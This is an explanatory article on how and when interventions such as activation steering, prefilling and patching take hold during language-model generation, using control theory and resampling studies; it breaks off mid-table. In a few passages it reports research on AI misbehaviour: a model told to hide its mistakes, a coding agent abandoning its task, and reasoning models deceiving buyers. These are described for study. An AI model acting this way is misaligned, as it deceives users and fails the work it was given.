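# When an intervention on a language model takes hold during generation

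## Steering, prefilling and patching, and how a change reaches later text

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time, computing each token from all the tokens before it. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers shape a model's behaviour mainly through training, which sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes. An intervention leaves the weights unchanged and, while the model is writing, alters either the text so far or the internal states from which the model computes the next token. Researchers intervene to learn how models work, and developers to control format, tone or safety. For example, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used interventions to restore honest answers in a model whose instructions told it to hide its own mistakes.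 The timing of an intervention matters a great deal because of how a model generates text.

### One step of generation

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, set out the standard arithmetic. If *h*ᵢ is the vector at position *i* when it enters a layer, the layer makes two additions:

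*h̃*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ + Attn(*h*₁, …, *h*ᵢ)

*h*ᵢ (next layer) = *h̃*ᵢ + MLP(*h̃*ᵢ)

Attn is attention, which gathers information from position *i* and the positions before it. MLP is a small network that works on position *i* alone. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the newest position by a matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling rule then picks one token, which joins the context, and the loop runs again. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) stress in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* that generated tokens are both outputs and inputs to later passes, and everything below depends on this.

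Attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one position to another. At every layer, the model computes a key and a value from each position's vector, and a query from the current position's vector. The weight on an earlier position *j* is proportional to exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*), where *q* is the query, *k*ⱼ is the key at position *j*, and *d* is their dimension. The weighted average of the values determines what attention adds to the stream. Because no position attends to later ones, a token's keys and values stay the same once computed, and the software stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. When the model processes a new token, it can use information from earlier positions only through this cache.

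### Three ways to intervene

Activation steering adds a chosen vector *v* to the residual stream at some layer, changing the state *h* to *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the change. Researchers usually compute *v* as the difference between the model's average state on texts that show some property and its average state on texts that lack it. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) used a related statistical method to derive a past-tense vector from sentences labelled by tense. They then prompted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to repeat "It is snowing." When they added the vector at the token just before the verb, the model wrote "It was snowing."

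Prefilling means writing the first tokens of the model's reply and letting the model continue from there. (Engineers also use "prefill" to mean processing the prompt.) Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* gives the example of a question about the model's favourite colour, where the developer starts the answer with "if I had to pick, it would be green because" and the model supplies the reason. A single opening brace is enough to make the model skip its preamble and produce JSON, a data format that programs can read. Providers can withdraw the option. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, does not support prefilling, according to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026). Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can still prefill.

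Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another run, to see what that state causes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the experimenter runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its states. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one state with its saved counterpart, and measures how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a state that moves the answer carries information about the landmark, and a state that only encodes "this is an English sentence" has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the direction of the swap matters. Putting a state from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while putting a corrupted state into an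 intact run tests whether the state is necessary for the behaviour. If two components can each produce the behaviour alone, corrupting just one of them changes nothing, which can lead to the wrong conclusion that neither matters.

Patching works best when the two runs line up token for token. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models cope with garbled prompts, patches only with corruptions that keep the number of tokens the same, so that positions in the two runs correspond. Matching positions is harder in long replies, because if two runs diverge at the tenth token, the hundredth token of one has no natural counterpart in the other.

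### How a change at one token reaches the hundredth token after it

If someone steers the model at token *t* and then stops, the vector is no longer being added at token *t*+100. Its effects can remain in the cached keys and values and in the text the model has generated.

An intervention can reach later text through the key-value cache. A vector added to the residual stream after layer 20 alters what layers 21 and above compute at that position, including the keys and values they store. Every later token attends to those entries, and its own entries then carry some of the change forward. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) uses this route. Its method adds vectors to the stored keys and values of one past token, once, after the model has processed the prompt, and generation then runs on the edited cache. The paper calls the spread to future tokens "horizontal" and the spread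 through the layers above "vertical". If someone adds the vector after the last layer, no further layer turns it into a key or a value, so it can reach later text only by changing which token the model writes.

In the text route, steering changes the probabilities, the sampling rule picks a different token, and the model then reads that token as part of its context. If the token is "was" instead of "is", the model continues a past-tense sentence even if steering has stopped. Prefilling works only by this route, because the model computes the same cache entries for a prefilled word as it would have if it had sampled the word itself.

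Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, changing the state of one existing token can give an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) exactly the output that an extra word in the prompt would have given it. The proof covers one layer with the rest of the context held fixed, and they do not claim that whole models behave this way. Still, the result makes it plausible that editing a single state can affect later text much as adding an instruction does.

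Ordinary steering can affect later text through both the cache and the words already generated, so a late effect alone doesn't show which route carried it. Experimenters can separate the two by holding the words fixed. Vitenko (2026) did this in *VERS* and found that the steered cache entries barely changed the later tokens. Wiping a cache entry also doesn't remove everything that came from it. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) set the stored keys and values of a single prompt word to zero, and they note that later prompt tokens keep whatever they had already absorbed from that word.

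### A changed token and a changed result

An intervention's effect on the next token is easy to measure, but it can overstate or understate the effect on later text.

Small edits can easily change a model's next token. In one case from Jiang and colleagues, a model was about to write "complete", at a probability of 14.4 per cent. Deleting the word "and" from the preceding text cut this to 8.5 per cent, which made "significant" the most likely next word at 12.1 per cent. Many such changes have no lasting effect, and the effects of much larger disturbances can also fade. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took nine models that write out their reasoning before they answer and altered that reasoning at five points, from a tenth to nine tenths of the way through. They inserted random characters, false mathematical facts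 or a wrong step, or replaced a step with a paragraph of Wikipedia. They then let the model continue eight times from each altered text and counted a problem as robust if at least five of the eight continuations ended in the right answer. In most conditions robustness was nearly perfect, though it was lower when the alteration came early. Random or misleading insertions could still make the reasoning more than three times as long. The study used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so the models were likely to reach the right answer from the start. The same alterations might well have more effect on problems at the edge of a model's ability.

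Steering can also change a model's text substantially with little effect on its accuracy. Vitenko built a vector that steers a small reasoning model away from double-checking its work and added it at paragraph breaks. On a standard set of school-level word problems, the model wrote 45.8 per cent fewer tokens, while its accuracy fell by only 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points, so the effect on accuracy depended on the task as well as the vector.

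An intervention that has no visible effect at the next token may still change later text. Zhu and Zhu steered models over a short span that began at the last token of the prompt, in some cases over that token only, and found that this could control the format of the final answer after a stretch of reasoning. A check at the first word of the reasoning would have missed this effect, because the format of the answer can't show there. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly argues that single-token scores in patching experiments are often too narrow to establish whether a model has formed a lasting state such as "follow this instruction".

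### Three tests for taking hold

An intervention takes hold when it changes the distribution of final outputs and the change persists after the intervention stops. Three tests follow from this definition.

An intervention has taken hold only if it shifts the outcome distribution, which is the probabilities of the possible final results when the model generates repeatedly from a given position. Researchers estimate this distribution by resampling. One altered reply proves little, because two runs from the same prompt differ anyway when the sampling is random. It also matters what one counts as a result. Vitenko barred the model from beginning a paragraph with words such as "Wait" or "But", and paragraphs of detectable doubt fell by 88.5 per cent. In a worked example, however, the model went on checking its answer in Chinese, so counting English doubt words would have made the intervention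 look successful.

The shift also has to last after the intervention ends, which can't be tested if the steering never stops. Vitenko found that steered answers stayed almost free of detected doubt up to the fiftieth paragraph, but Vitenko added the vector again at every paragraph break, so this shows only that the effect doesn't weaken with repetition. Zhu and Zhu's formatting result can show that a shift lasts, because the steering ended long before the answer appeared.

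Finally, a random change of the same size must not produce the shift, since any large enough change can disrupt a model and alter its answers. On 120 questions, Vitenko compared an earlier version of the vector with a random vector of equal length, added at the same places. Without steering, 41.8 per cent of the sixth to tenth paragraphs began with a doubt word, compared with 0.4 per cent under the real vector and 40.2 per cent under the random one. The effect therefore came from the vector's direction. For interventions on text, the unrelated paragraphs and random characters used by von Recum and colleagues can serve as the same kind of control.

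### Onset, duration, strength and depth

Three settings describe an intervention during generation: its onset (the token position where it starts), its duration (the number of positions it covers) and its strength (the size of the change). In Vitenko's final settings, for example, steering starts no earlier than the 256th generated token, is applied at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer, and adds a vector with the same norm as the state it modifies.

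Steering strength is hard to compare across models unless it is stated relative to the length of each model's internal vectors. Klerings and colleagues needed α between 5 and 25 for a Llama model and between 100 and 250 for a Qwen model, whose internal vectors are generally longer. Zhu and Zhu give conditions under which a stronger push at one position has approximately the same effect on attention as a weaker push spread over several. Comparing steering at one token with steering at every token, at the same α, therefore changes the total amount of steering as well as its timing.

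A residual-stream vector has both a layer and a position, so "early" can refer to depth in the model or to place in the text. An intervention at layer 5 on the last token of a reply is early in depth but late in the text. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting a patching study with the residual stream and sweeping over both layers and positions, which keeps the two separate. In the snowing example, a difference of one token in position changed the result. The past-tense vector worked at the token before the verb but did nothing at the verb itself. This is consistent with how generation works, since the vector at a position produces the *following* token and "is" was already in the text. Applying the vector across the final tokens of the context at every step produced a sentence that began "It was a day". These cases come from a small study and were inspected by hand, so they illustrate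 the mechanism but don't measure how common it is.

### Where a limited number of interventions should go

Steering every token would remove the need to choose when to steer, but it can degrade the text. Klerings and colleagues saw late or prolonged steering push sentences off topic or into nonsense, and Herbster and colleagues found that uniform steering made a model repeat itself heavily over a long conversation. So there is good reason to limit the share of tokens steered and to choose those where an intervention of fixed size most changes the final outcome.

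Researchers have intervened at different points in a reply. Zhu and Zhu intervene only at the start, while Vitenko intervenes at each paragraph break, or about 3 to 5 per cent of all tokens. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) chooses the points by comparing two models. An ordinary model writes the reply while a model trained for reasoning computes its own prediction at every token. Where the two disagree unusually sharply, the reasoning model supplies that one token and the ordinary model then continues. Interventions are rare, but both models have to run for the whole reply to detect the disagreements. A rule fixed in advance avoids this extra computation, provided that the tokens where intervening has the most effect fall in predictable places.

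## What control theory predicts about early and late interventions

Control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that studies how inputs change a system over time, gives conditions under which an early intervention has a larger effect than a late one. These conditions suggest when a schedule of interventions fixed in advance could work.

The state of a system is all the information needed at a given moment to work out how the system will continue without outside input. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the key-value cache. An input is anything added from outside, such as a steering vector or a prefilled word. The reachable set of a state contains every outcome that some allowed sequence of inputs can produce from that state in the time available. A system is controllable if the reachable set of every starting state contains every target. Controllability establishes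 only that a suitable sequence of inputs exists. The best time to apply the inputs depends on how the system changes their effects over time, which can be shown with a system whose state is a single number.

### Pushes that fade and pushes that grow

Suppose the state *x* changes by the rule

*x*(*t*+1) = *a* *x*(*t*) + *b* *u*(*t*)

where *u*(*t*) is the push at step *t*, *b* is the strength of the system's response, and *a* is the factor by which the state shrinks or grows at each step. The push adds *b* *u*(*t*) to the next state. Every later step multiplies that addition by *a*, and *T*−*t*−1 such steps remain before the final state *x*(*T*). A unit push at step *t* therefore changes *x*(*T*) by

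*b* *a*ᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹

With *T* = 20, *b* = 1 and *a* = 0.9, a unit push at step 0 shrinks to 0.14 by the end, while one at step 18 still contributes 0.9. If *a* is 1.1 instead, the push at step 0 grows to 6.1 and the one at step 18 only to 1.1. Later pushes therefore have more effect on the final state when disturbances fade, and less when they grow.

The leverage of a position is how much an intervention of fixed size there changes the final outcome. In this system it is the expression above. If *a* varies from step to step, the leverage at step *t* is *b* times the product of all the later factors, so it rises while *a* is below one and falls while *a* is above one. For example, if *a* is 0.9 up to step 9 and 1.1 from step 10 on, a unit push has the largest effect at step 9, just before the system starts to amplify. It moves the final state by 2.6 there, compared with 1.0 at step 0 or step 19.

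### The least-effort schedule

The controllability Gramian adds up the squared leverage of every step:

*W* = *b*²(1 + *a*² + *a*⁴ + … + *a*²ᵀ⁻²)

If effort is the sum of the squared pushes, the cheapest way to shift the final state by an amount *d* is

*u*(*t*) = *b* *a*ᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹ *d* / *W*

and the total effort is *d*²/*W*. Each push is proportional to the leverage of its step. The table gives the schedule for *d* = 1.

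| Step | Leverage, *a* = 0.9 | Cheapest push, *a* = 0.9 | Leverage, *a* = 1.1 | Cheapest push, *a* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.026 | 6.1 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.044 | 3.8 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.075 | 2.4 | 0.011 |
| 15 | 0.66 | 0.127 | 1.5 | 0.007 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.174 | 1.1 | 0.005 |

*W* is 5.2 in the fading system and 211 in the growing one, so the minimum energy (the sum of squared pushes) needed for the same shift is 0.19 in the first and 0.005 in the second. In the fading system, making the whole shift with a single push takes an energy of 1 at the last step and 55 at step 0. Equal pushes at all 20 steps take 0.26, about a third more than the minimum, so someone who doesn't know how leverage varies loses little by steering steadily. Over 200 steps, steady steering takes ten times the minimum, because most of the energy goes into steps whose effect has faded by the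 end.

The best timing also depends on how effort is measured. Summing the squares of the pushes penalises large ones disproportionately, which favours spreading the effort across steps. If effort is the sum of the pushes' sizes, the plan that takes the least effort puts everything on the single step with the most leverage. If the strength is fixed and only a certain share of tokens can be steered, the best plan steers the tokens with the most leverage.

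When the state is a vector, matrices *A* and *B* replace *a* and *b*, and the Gramian becomes the sum of *A*ʲ*BB*′(*A*′)ʲ for *j* from 0 to *T*−1, where the prime marks a transpose. The system is controllable exactly when the Gramian has an inverse. Moving the state along directions in which the Gramian is small requires the largest inputs. One direction can fade while another grows, so the best onset for changing a reply's tone may differ from the best onset for changing its conclusion.

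### Whether generation amplifies small changes

Researchers have to measure which of the two cases a language model resembles, usually with the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate per step at which two nearby states separate. For the one-number system, this exponent is the natural logarithm of *a*, which is −0.11 in the fading case and +0.10 in the growing one.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters that always chose the most probable next token. They made tiny random changes to the vectors that represent the prompt and compared the resulting runs. In about 90 per cent of pairs, the two runs wrote identical tokens for a while, and the distance between their internal states could even shrink, which gave a negative exponent. Once the difference changed a token, the exponent turned positive and the texts diverged quickly.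 A small change in this model therefore seems to fade until it changes a token, and then grows.

Jaca and colleagues also limited how far back each token could attend. The runs never separated when each token could attend only to itself, but they separated almost immediately when the span was very short. At intermediate spans they never separated, because the altered prompt moved out of range before it had changed any token. At long spans they separated after a delay. The change therefore persists because later tokens keep attending to the earlier positions. These runs used a single model and no random sampling.

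A loop without discrete tokens behaves more like the textbook systems. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, fed models the average of all token embeddings (the vectors by which a model represents its input tokens), weighted by the predicted probabilities, in place of one chosen token. One step of this loop multiplies a small difference by

(1/τ) Σ *J*

where τ is the sampling temperature, *J* measures how far the network's final state moves when its input moves, and Σ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the predicted probabilities. Σ is large when several dissimilar tokens compete for the next place and close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability.

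Across models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Jones found that temperature and steering strength moved the loop between repeating text and chaos. In one map of settings for the smallest model, 30 per cent were chaotic over the measured horizon. In the chaotic part of a neighbouring map, the median exponent was 0.30, which means a small difference doubles roughly every two steps. Rounding errors from a change in how the software grouped requests altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 periodic ones. Most of the growth in small differences that steering added came from the competition between next tokens, and little came from the rest of the network.

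The loop's prompt is fixed and its only memory is one fed-back vector. Jones stresses that ordinary sampled generation is a different system, so the exponents don't carry over to it. The formula does give a reason to look for larger intervention effects at tokens where the model's prediction is divided.

### Two stable states

A linear system treats a push the same way wherever the state happens to be, so it can't represent a commitment. A system with two stable states can. Take

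*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + 0.2(*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t*)³) + *u*(*t*)

Without intervention, *x* moves to the stable state at +1 from any small positive value and to the one at −1 from any small negative value, so zero is the boundary. Small differences in *x* are multiplied by about 1.2 per step near the boundary and by about 0.6 near either stable state.

The state starts at *x* = 0.01, just on the positive side of the boundary at zero, and receives one push of −0.1. A push at any step from 0 to 11 carries it across the boundary, and it ends at −1. At step 12, the same push leaves it slightly above zero, and it ends at +1. By step 30, the state has reached 0.96 without a push, and changing the result takes a push nearly ten times as large. An intervention only has to come while the state is close enough to the boundary for the push to carry it across. If a system reaches a boundary late in the process,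 the useful period for intervening is also late.

Jones found a close counterpart in the continuous loop. At 9,675 of 49,152 settings, the same model had two families of stable loops, one producing text that began with "The" after a blank line and the other producing "is". The starting state determined which family appeared.

### Critical windows

In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) developed a theory of such commitments that applies directly to sampled text. They treat a model's possible replies as a mixture of groups, such as right and wrong answers. They take a finished reply from one group, delete its last *n* tokens, and let the model rewrite the ending. The new reply nearly always falls in the same group if *n* is small, but if *n* is large, the new replies are spread across the groups in their original proportions. A critical window is the stretch of the reply over which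 the result changes from the first case to the second.

The theorem uses total variation distance, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that never produce the same text. Let *S* be a small group inside a larger group *G*. Suppose that after the deletion the remaining texts from *S* and from *G* are at most ε apart, while those from *G* and from everything outside *G* are at least 1−ε² apart. Rewriting then gives a distribution within

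ε(1 + max(1, *R*)/√2)

of *G*, where *R* is the probability of replies outside *G* divided by the probability of replies inside it. In other words, the deletion has removed what made *S* special within *G* and kept what distinguishes *G* from the rest. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions. It also doesn't guarantee that a window is short. A short window requires the groups' texts to become distinguishable within a few tokens.

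Refusal is the clearest example. Li and colleagues model refusals as opening with a stock phrase, which makes refusing and complying replies nearly disjoint within the first *k* tokens, so the window is *k* tokens wide. They give the same account of a coding agent that stopped working to look at pictures of Yellowstone, except that its window opened in the middle of the task.

Their model of problem-solving has a less obvious window. A solver takes steps of +1 or −1, reaches the solution at +*A* and a wrong answer at −*A*. In a strong mode each step is +1 with probability 0.5 + Δ, and in a weak mode with probability 0.5 − Δ. After *n* steps the average positions of the two modes differ by 4Δ*n*, while chance spreads each of them by about √*n*. The modes therefore become distinguishable after a number of steps of order 1/Δ², however long the solution is. Li and colleagues prove a bound that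 puts the end of the window at ln(2/ε²)/(2Δ²) steps, provided *A* is larger than this. With ε = 0.01, that is 495 steps for Δ = 0.1 and 124 steps for Δ = 0.2, so the window gets shorter as the difference between good and bad reasoning grows.

In most of the real solutions that Li and colleagues tested, the answer became fixed gradually rather than abruptly. They cut replies to 400 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, at successive fractions of their length and had three models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters rewrite each ending 100 times. They counted an abrupt change, or window, wherever the chance of getting the same answer back rose by more than 0.5 from one cut to the next. Windows appeared in 42 per cent of a Llama model's replies, 30 per cent of a Phi model's and 17 per cent of a Qwen model's. Replies with a window were correct less often than those without one.

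The theorem is about deleting and rewriting, so it shows where the result is still undecided, but not how far a steering vector of a given size would move the result.

### One-time and recurring decisions

Some features of a reply depend on a single decision, such as whether to refuse, while others are decided repeatedly, such as the tense of each verb or whether to express doubt at the start of a paragraph. Li and colleagues tested an extreme case of the second kind by asking a Llama model to fill in five unrelated blanks (pirate or ninja, dog or cat, and so on). Over 10,000 generations, the chance of recovering the original answers jumped at each blank. One reply can therefore contain several critical windows, and an intervention at the first blank has no obvious way to determine the answer at the fourth.

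In the one-number system, holding *x* at a level *d* at every step, starting from zero, takes an opening push of *d*/*b* and then a push of (1−*a*)*d*/*b* at each later step. If *a* = 0.9, each later push is a tenth of the first, but if *a* = 1.1, the later pushes are negative because *x* would otherwise grow past *d*. A strong first push followed by small repeated corrections is therefore a natural schedule for a feature that fades.

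The choice of score can also reverse the comparison between early and late interventions. In the fading system, a unit push at step 0 adds only 0.14 to the final state, but it adds 8.8 to the total of all 20 states, compared with 1.9 for a push at step 18. This alone will make early steering look better in a study that averages tone over a whole reply, even if none of the early push remains in the last sentence.

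### How far prompts can control a model

Research combining control theory and language models is recent, and the survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as fragmented and lacking a unified framework. Even "time" has had at least three meanings: tokens, dialogue turns, and network layers.

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) gave one of the first formal results. It defined controllability as almost certain reachability and proved that a well-trained chatbot is controllable within a space of meanings, so an adversary could steer it to any state in that space. The result depends on the paper's definition of meaning. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) objects that this definition leaves out meaningless strings, which automated prompt searches often find.

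Bhargava and colleagues defined the input at each step as either a token or nothing, with the model writing a token only when there is no input. This definition covers prefilling as well as prompting. They then searched for short prompts that, placed before passages from Wikipedia, would make a chosen token the model's top prediction for what comes next. Prompts of at most ten tokens worked at least 97 per cent of the time when the target was the passage's true next token, and at least 85 per cent of the time when it was any of the 75 most likely tokens. Prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. These figures are lower bounds because a search can miss a prompt that works. For a single attention layer, they also proved an upper bound, a condition that any reachable output must meet. But every prompt came before the text and every target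 was one token long, so the experiments don't compare early and late inputs.

Longer interactions turn out to be harder to control. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate reachable sets by sampling. They divide the possible values of some measured property into *N* bins, draw inputs at random, and record which bins the outputs fall into. To find, with confidence 1−δ, every bin that receives at least a share *p* of the outputs, one needs a number of samples no smaller than *N* and no smaller than

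ln(*N*/δ) / −ln(1−*p*)

With ten bins and both *p* and δ set to 5 per cent, this takes 104 samples. Intersecting the reachable sets from many starting texts then gives an estimate of what the user can reach from nearly all of them. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but the guarantee holds only for the inputs and starting texts the experimenter chose to sample.

Cheng and colleagues asked three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters for stories with a specified formality score between 0 and 1, and after each attempt told the model its score and the target. Without examples, none was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples in the opening request, the Qwen and Gemma models became fully controllable, but the SmolLM model did not. Replies often overshot the target despite the exact feedback.

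In this experiment, a single turn with examples covered more of the range than five turns of feedback without examples for the Qwen and Gemma models, but less for the SmolLM model. Because examples and feedback contain different information, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intervening early or late, but it is evidence against a single rule for all models.

### Control from layer to layer

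Much of the work that applies control theory to activation steering concerns depth in the network. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats the layer number as time and shows that common steering methods then amount to proportional control. In proportional control, the push is a constant *K* times the current error, which is the gap between the actual state and the desired one.

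Proportional control leaves a lasting error when something keeps disturbing the system. If the error follows *e*(*k*+1) = (*a*−*K*)*e*(*k*) + *w*, with a constant disturbance *w*, it settles at *w*/(1−*a*+*K*). For *a* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.1, the error settles at 1 without control, 0.2 with *K* = 0.4 and 0.1 with *K* = 0.9. A larger *K* reduces the lasting error further but makes the error oscillate, and above *K* = 1.9 the oscillations grow. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use a PID controller, which adds an integral term that accumulates past errors to remove the lasting one, and a derivative term that responds to the error's rate of change to limit overshoot. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the error settled above zero with proportional control alone and came close to zero with the full PID controller.

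Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, go further and plan ahead through the layers. They approximate each layer by a matrix *A*ₖ and choose pushes *u*ₖ that minimise

Σ (*z*ₖ′*Q*ₖ*z*ₖ + *u*ₖ′*R*ₖ*u*ₖ)

where *z*ₖ is the deviation from the target at layer *k*. The matrices *Q*ₖ and *R*ₖ set the price of error and of effort. The least-effort schedule above demands an exact final state, and this version trades accuracy against effort instead.

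The plan works only if one matrix per layer is a fair approximation for different texts. Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 such matrices at each layer of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. Similarity reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was around 0.5 in between, even for related prompts. The approximation was good enough to cut toxic continuations from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent in that model, although the steered text was noticeably less predictable when scored by a second model. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) applied the method to robot-control models and found that some were much easier to steer than others.

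This controller is closed-loop, meaning it computes each push from the measured state, whereas an open-loop controller follows a schedule fixed in advance. But it uses this feedback only within the computation of a single token. Skifstad and colleagues do not plan across tokens. They apply the controller afresh at each one, and suggest that a longer plan could treat sampling as a disturbance. Neither method therefore gives a reason to steer the tenth token rather than the hundredth.

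### Where the analogy fails

Sampling adds noise, and a system that amplifies pushes also amplifies noise. If random noise of unit variance enters the one-number system at every step, the final state has a standard deviation of √*W*, which is 2.3 for *a* = 0.9 and 14.5 for *a* = 1.1. A unit push at its best moment moves the final state by 1 in the fading system and by 6.1 in the growing one, which is about 0.4 standard deviations in both cases. Early pushes still move the final state more than late ones in the growing system, but only later corrections can make a single run predictable.

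The state of a language model also grows with the text, and a transformer can read an old position directly from the cache at any later token. In the equations above, a push reaches the end only by passing through every state in between, and is multiplied by *a* each time. If attention were spread evenly over *n* earlier positions, each would have weight 1/*n*, so a push would be diluted as the text grew, but an early position would count as much as a recent one. Real attention is uneven, and a later token can put most of its attention on one old position and almost none on hundreds of newer ones. The influence of a push can therefore disappear for a long stretch and return, which no constant *a* can reproduce. Experiments that repeat one intervention at different positions are needed to measure how its effect varies.

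Finally, the target is usually a distribution, for example a refusal rate of 99 per cent, and not a point in the state space. This calls for a different formula for leverage. Let *V* be the probability that the reply will end in the outcome of interest if the model continues without interference. An intervention at one token changes the next-token probabilities from *p* to *q* and then stops. If it acts only through the word it selects, it changes the probability of the outcome by

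Σ (*q*(*w*) − *p*(*w*)) *V*(*w*)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens *w*, and *V*(*w*) is the probability of the outcome once *w* is in the text. Suppose "Yes" and "No" are equally likely and lead to the outcome with probability 0.9 and 0.1. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from "No" to "Yes" raises the chance of the outcome by 16 points. If both words lead to it with probability 0.5, the same push achieves nothing. A divided prediction is therefore necessary for a small push to have leverage by this route, but it isn't sufficient, because the competing words must also lead to different results.

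## Finding the point at which an output is settled

Before trying an intervention, researchers can find where a given outcome became fixed by resampling the reply from successive positions. The resampled replies give an estimate, at each position, of *V*, the probability of that outcome without interference.

### Resampling one reply

The procedure has six steps.

1. Generate one reply and keep it as the base text.
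2. Cut the base text after some token and let the model write the rest many times, with random sampling.
3. Classify each ending, for example as answer A, B, C or D, or as a refusal or an attempt to help.
4. Record the share of endings in each class. This estimates the outcome distribution at that position.
5. Repeat at other positions and plot the shares against position.
6. Look for change points, where the shares shift abruptly, and for the settled point, after which they stay close to their final values.

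The sampling in step 2 has to be random. A model that always takes the most probable token will write the same ending wherever its own text is cut, so the outcome will look settled from the first token. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, prove this and call such a test a tautology. The classes in step 3 matter too, because a reply can be settled in one respect and open in another. For example, its first three words may settle whether it refuses but not how long it will be.

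The method comes from Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. At each position they take up to ten candidates for the next token, each with a probability of at least 5 per cent, and let the model finish the text 30 times from each candidate. A second model extracts the final answers. The outcome distribution at position *t* is then

*o*ₜ = Σ *p*(*w*) *o*ₜ,*w*

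where *p*(*w*) is the probability of candidate *w* and *o*ₜ,*w* is the distribution of final answers once *w* is in the text. This takes more samples than a plain cut, but it also estimates *V*(*w*) for each competing token, which is what the leverage formula at the end of the previous section requires.

### How large a jump has to be

If the true probability of an outcome is *p*, the share observed in *n* endings has a standard error of

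√(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*)

If an outcome has a true probability of 50 per cent, an estimate from 30 samples has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so it will often come out near 40 or 60 per cent. The difference between two such estimates, made at different positions, has a standard error of about 13 points, so chance alone produces a difference of 25 points or more about one time in twenty.

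A reply of 200 tokens has 199 pairs of neighbouring positions, so even if its true curve is flat at 50 per cent, the plot will contain about ten jumps of 25 points or more. To keep the risk of any false jump in the reply to 5 per cent, the threshold has to be about 47 points. A solution that takes less computation is to pick out the candidate jumps and draw new endings on both sides of each. With 200 new endings per side, the standard error of the difference falls to 5 points. The comparison should use only the new endings, because the old ones were used to select the jump.

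The probability of the token at the jump provides another check. Suppose the model wrote a token that had probability *p*. Let *V*₁ be the probability of the outcome after that token and *V*₀ the probability if the model had written something else. Before the token, *V* = *pV*₁ + (1−*p*)*V*₀, so the token changes the probability of the outcome by

*V*₁ − *V* = (1−*p*)(*V*₁ − *V*₀)

When a model writes a token that had probability *p*, the probability of a given outcome can change by at most 1−*p*. For a token with 90 per cent probability, the limit is 10 percentage points, so a larger measured change must come from sampling error or from a neighbouring token.

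In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) put four reasoning models in five situations that reward lying, such as selling a car with hidden defects. They cut the reasoning after successive sentences and sampled 50 endings from each cut to estimate the probability of a deceptive answer. The standard error of the difference between two estimates is at most 10 percentage points, so they counted only jumps of more than 30. Between 16 and 58 per cent of the deceptive replies, depending on the model, contained such a jump towards deception. Few of these jumps can be due to chance, because they tested only 14 or 15 positions per reply. The first jump came, on average, 57 to 67 per cent of the way through the reasoning.

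The jumps also matched a change that people could see in the text. When a passage stopped just before the jump, a majority of its paid readers judged it deceptive in 26 per cent of cases. This rose to 79 per cent when the passage included the next sentence. But in three of the four models, most deceptive replies had no jump, so a method that detects only abrupt changes would miss most of them.

### Where sharp changes appear

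Bigelow and colleagues analysed GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model several generations old, on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They measured the distance of each outcome distribution from the one at the start of the reply, then fitted a statistical model that divides the resulting curve into straight segments. They counted a reply as having a change point if the probability of one under the statistical model was at least 90 per cent.

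| Task | What the model had to do | Replies with a change point |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is still heads up | 0% |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% |
| GSM8k | Solve school-level word problems | 27% |
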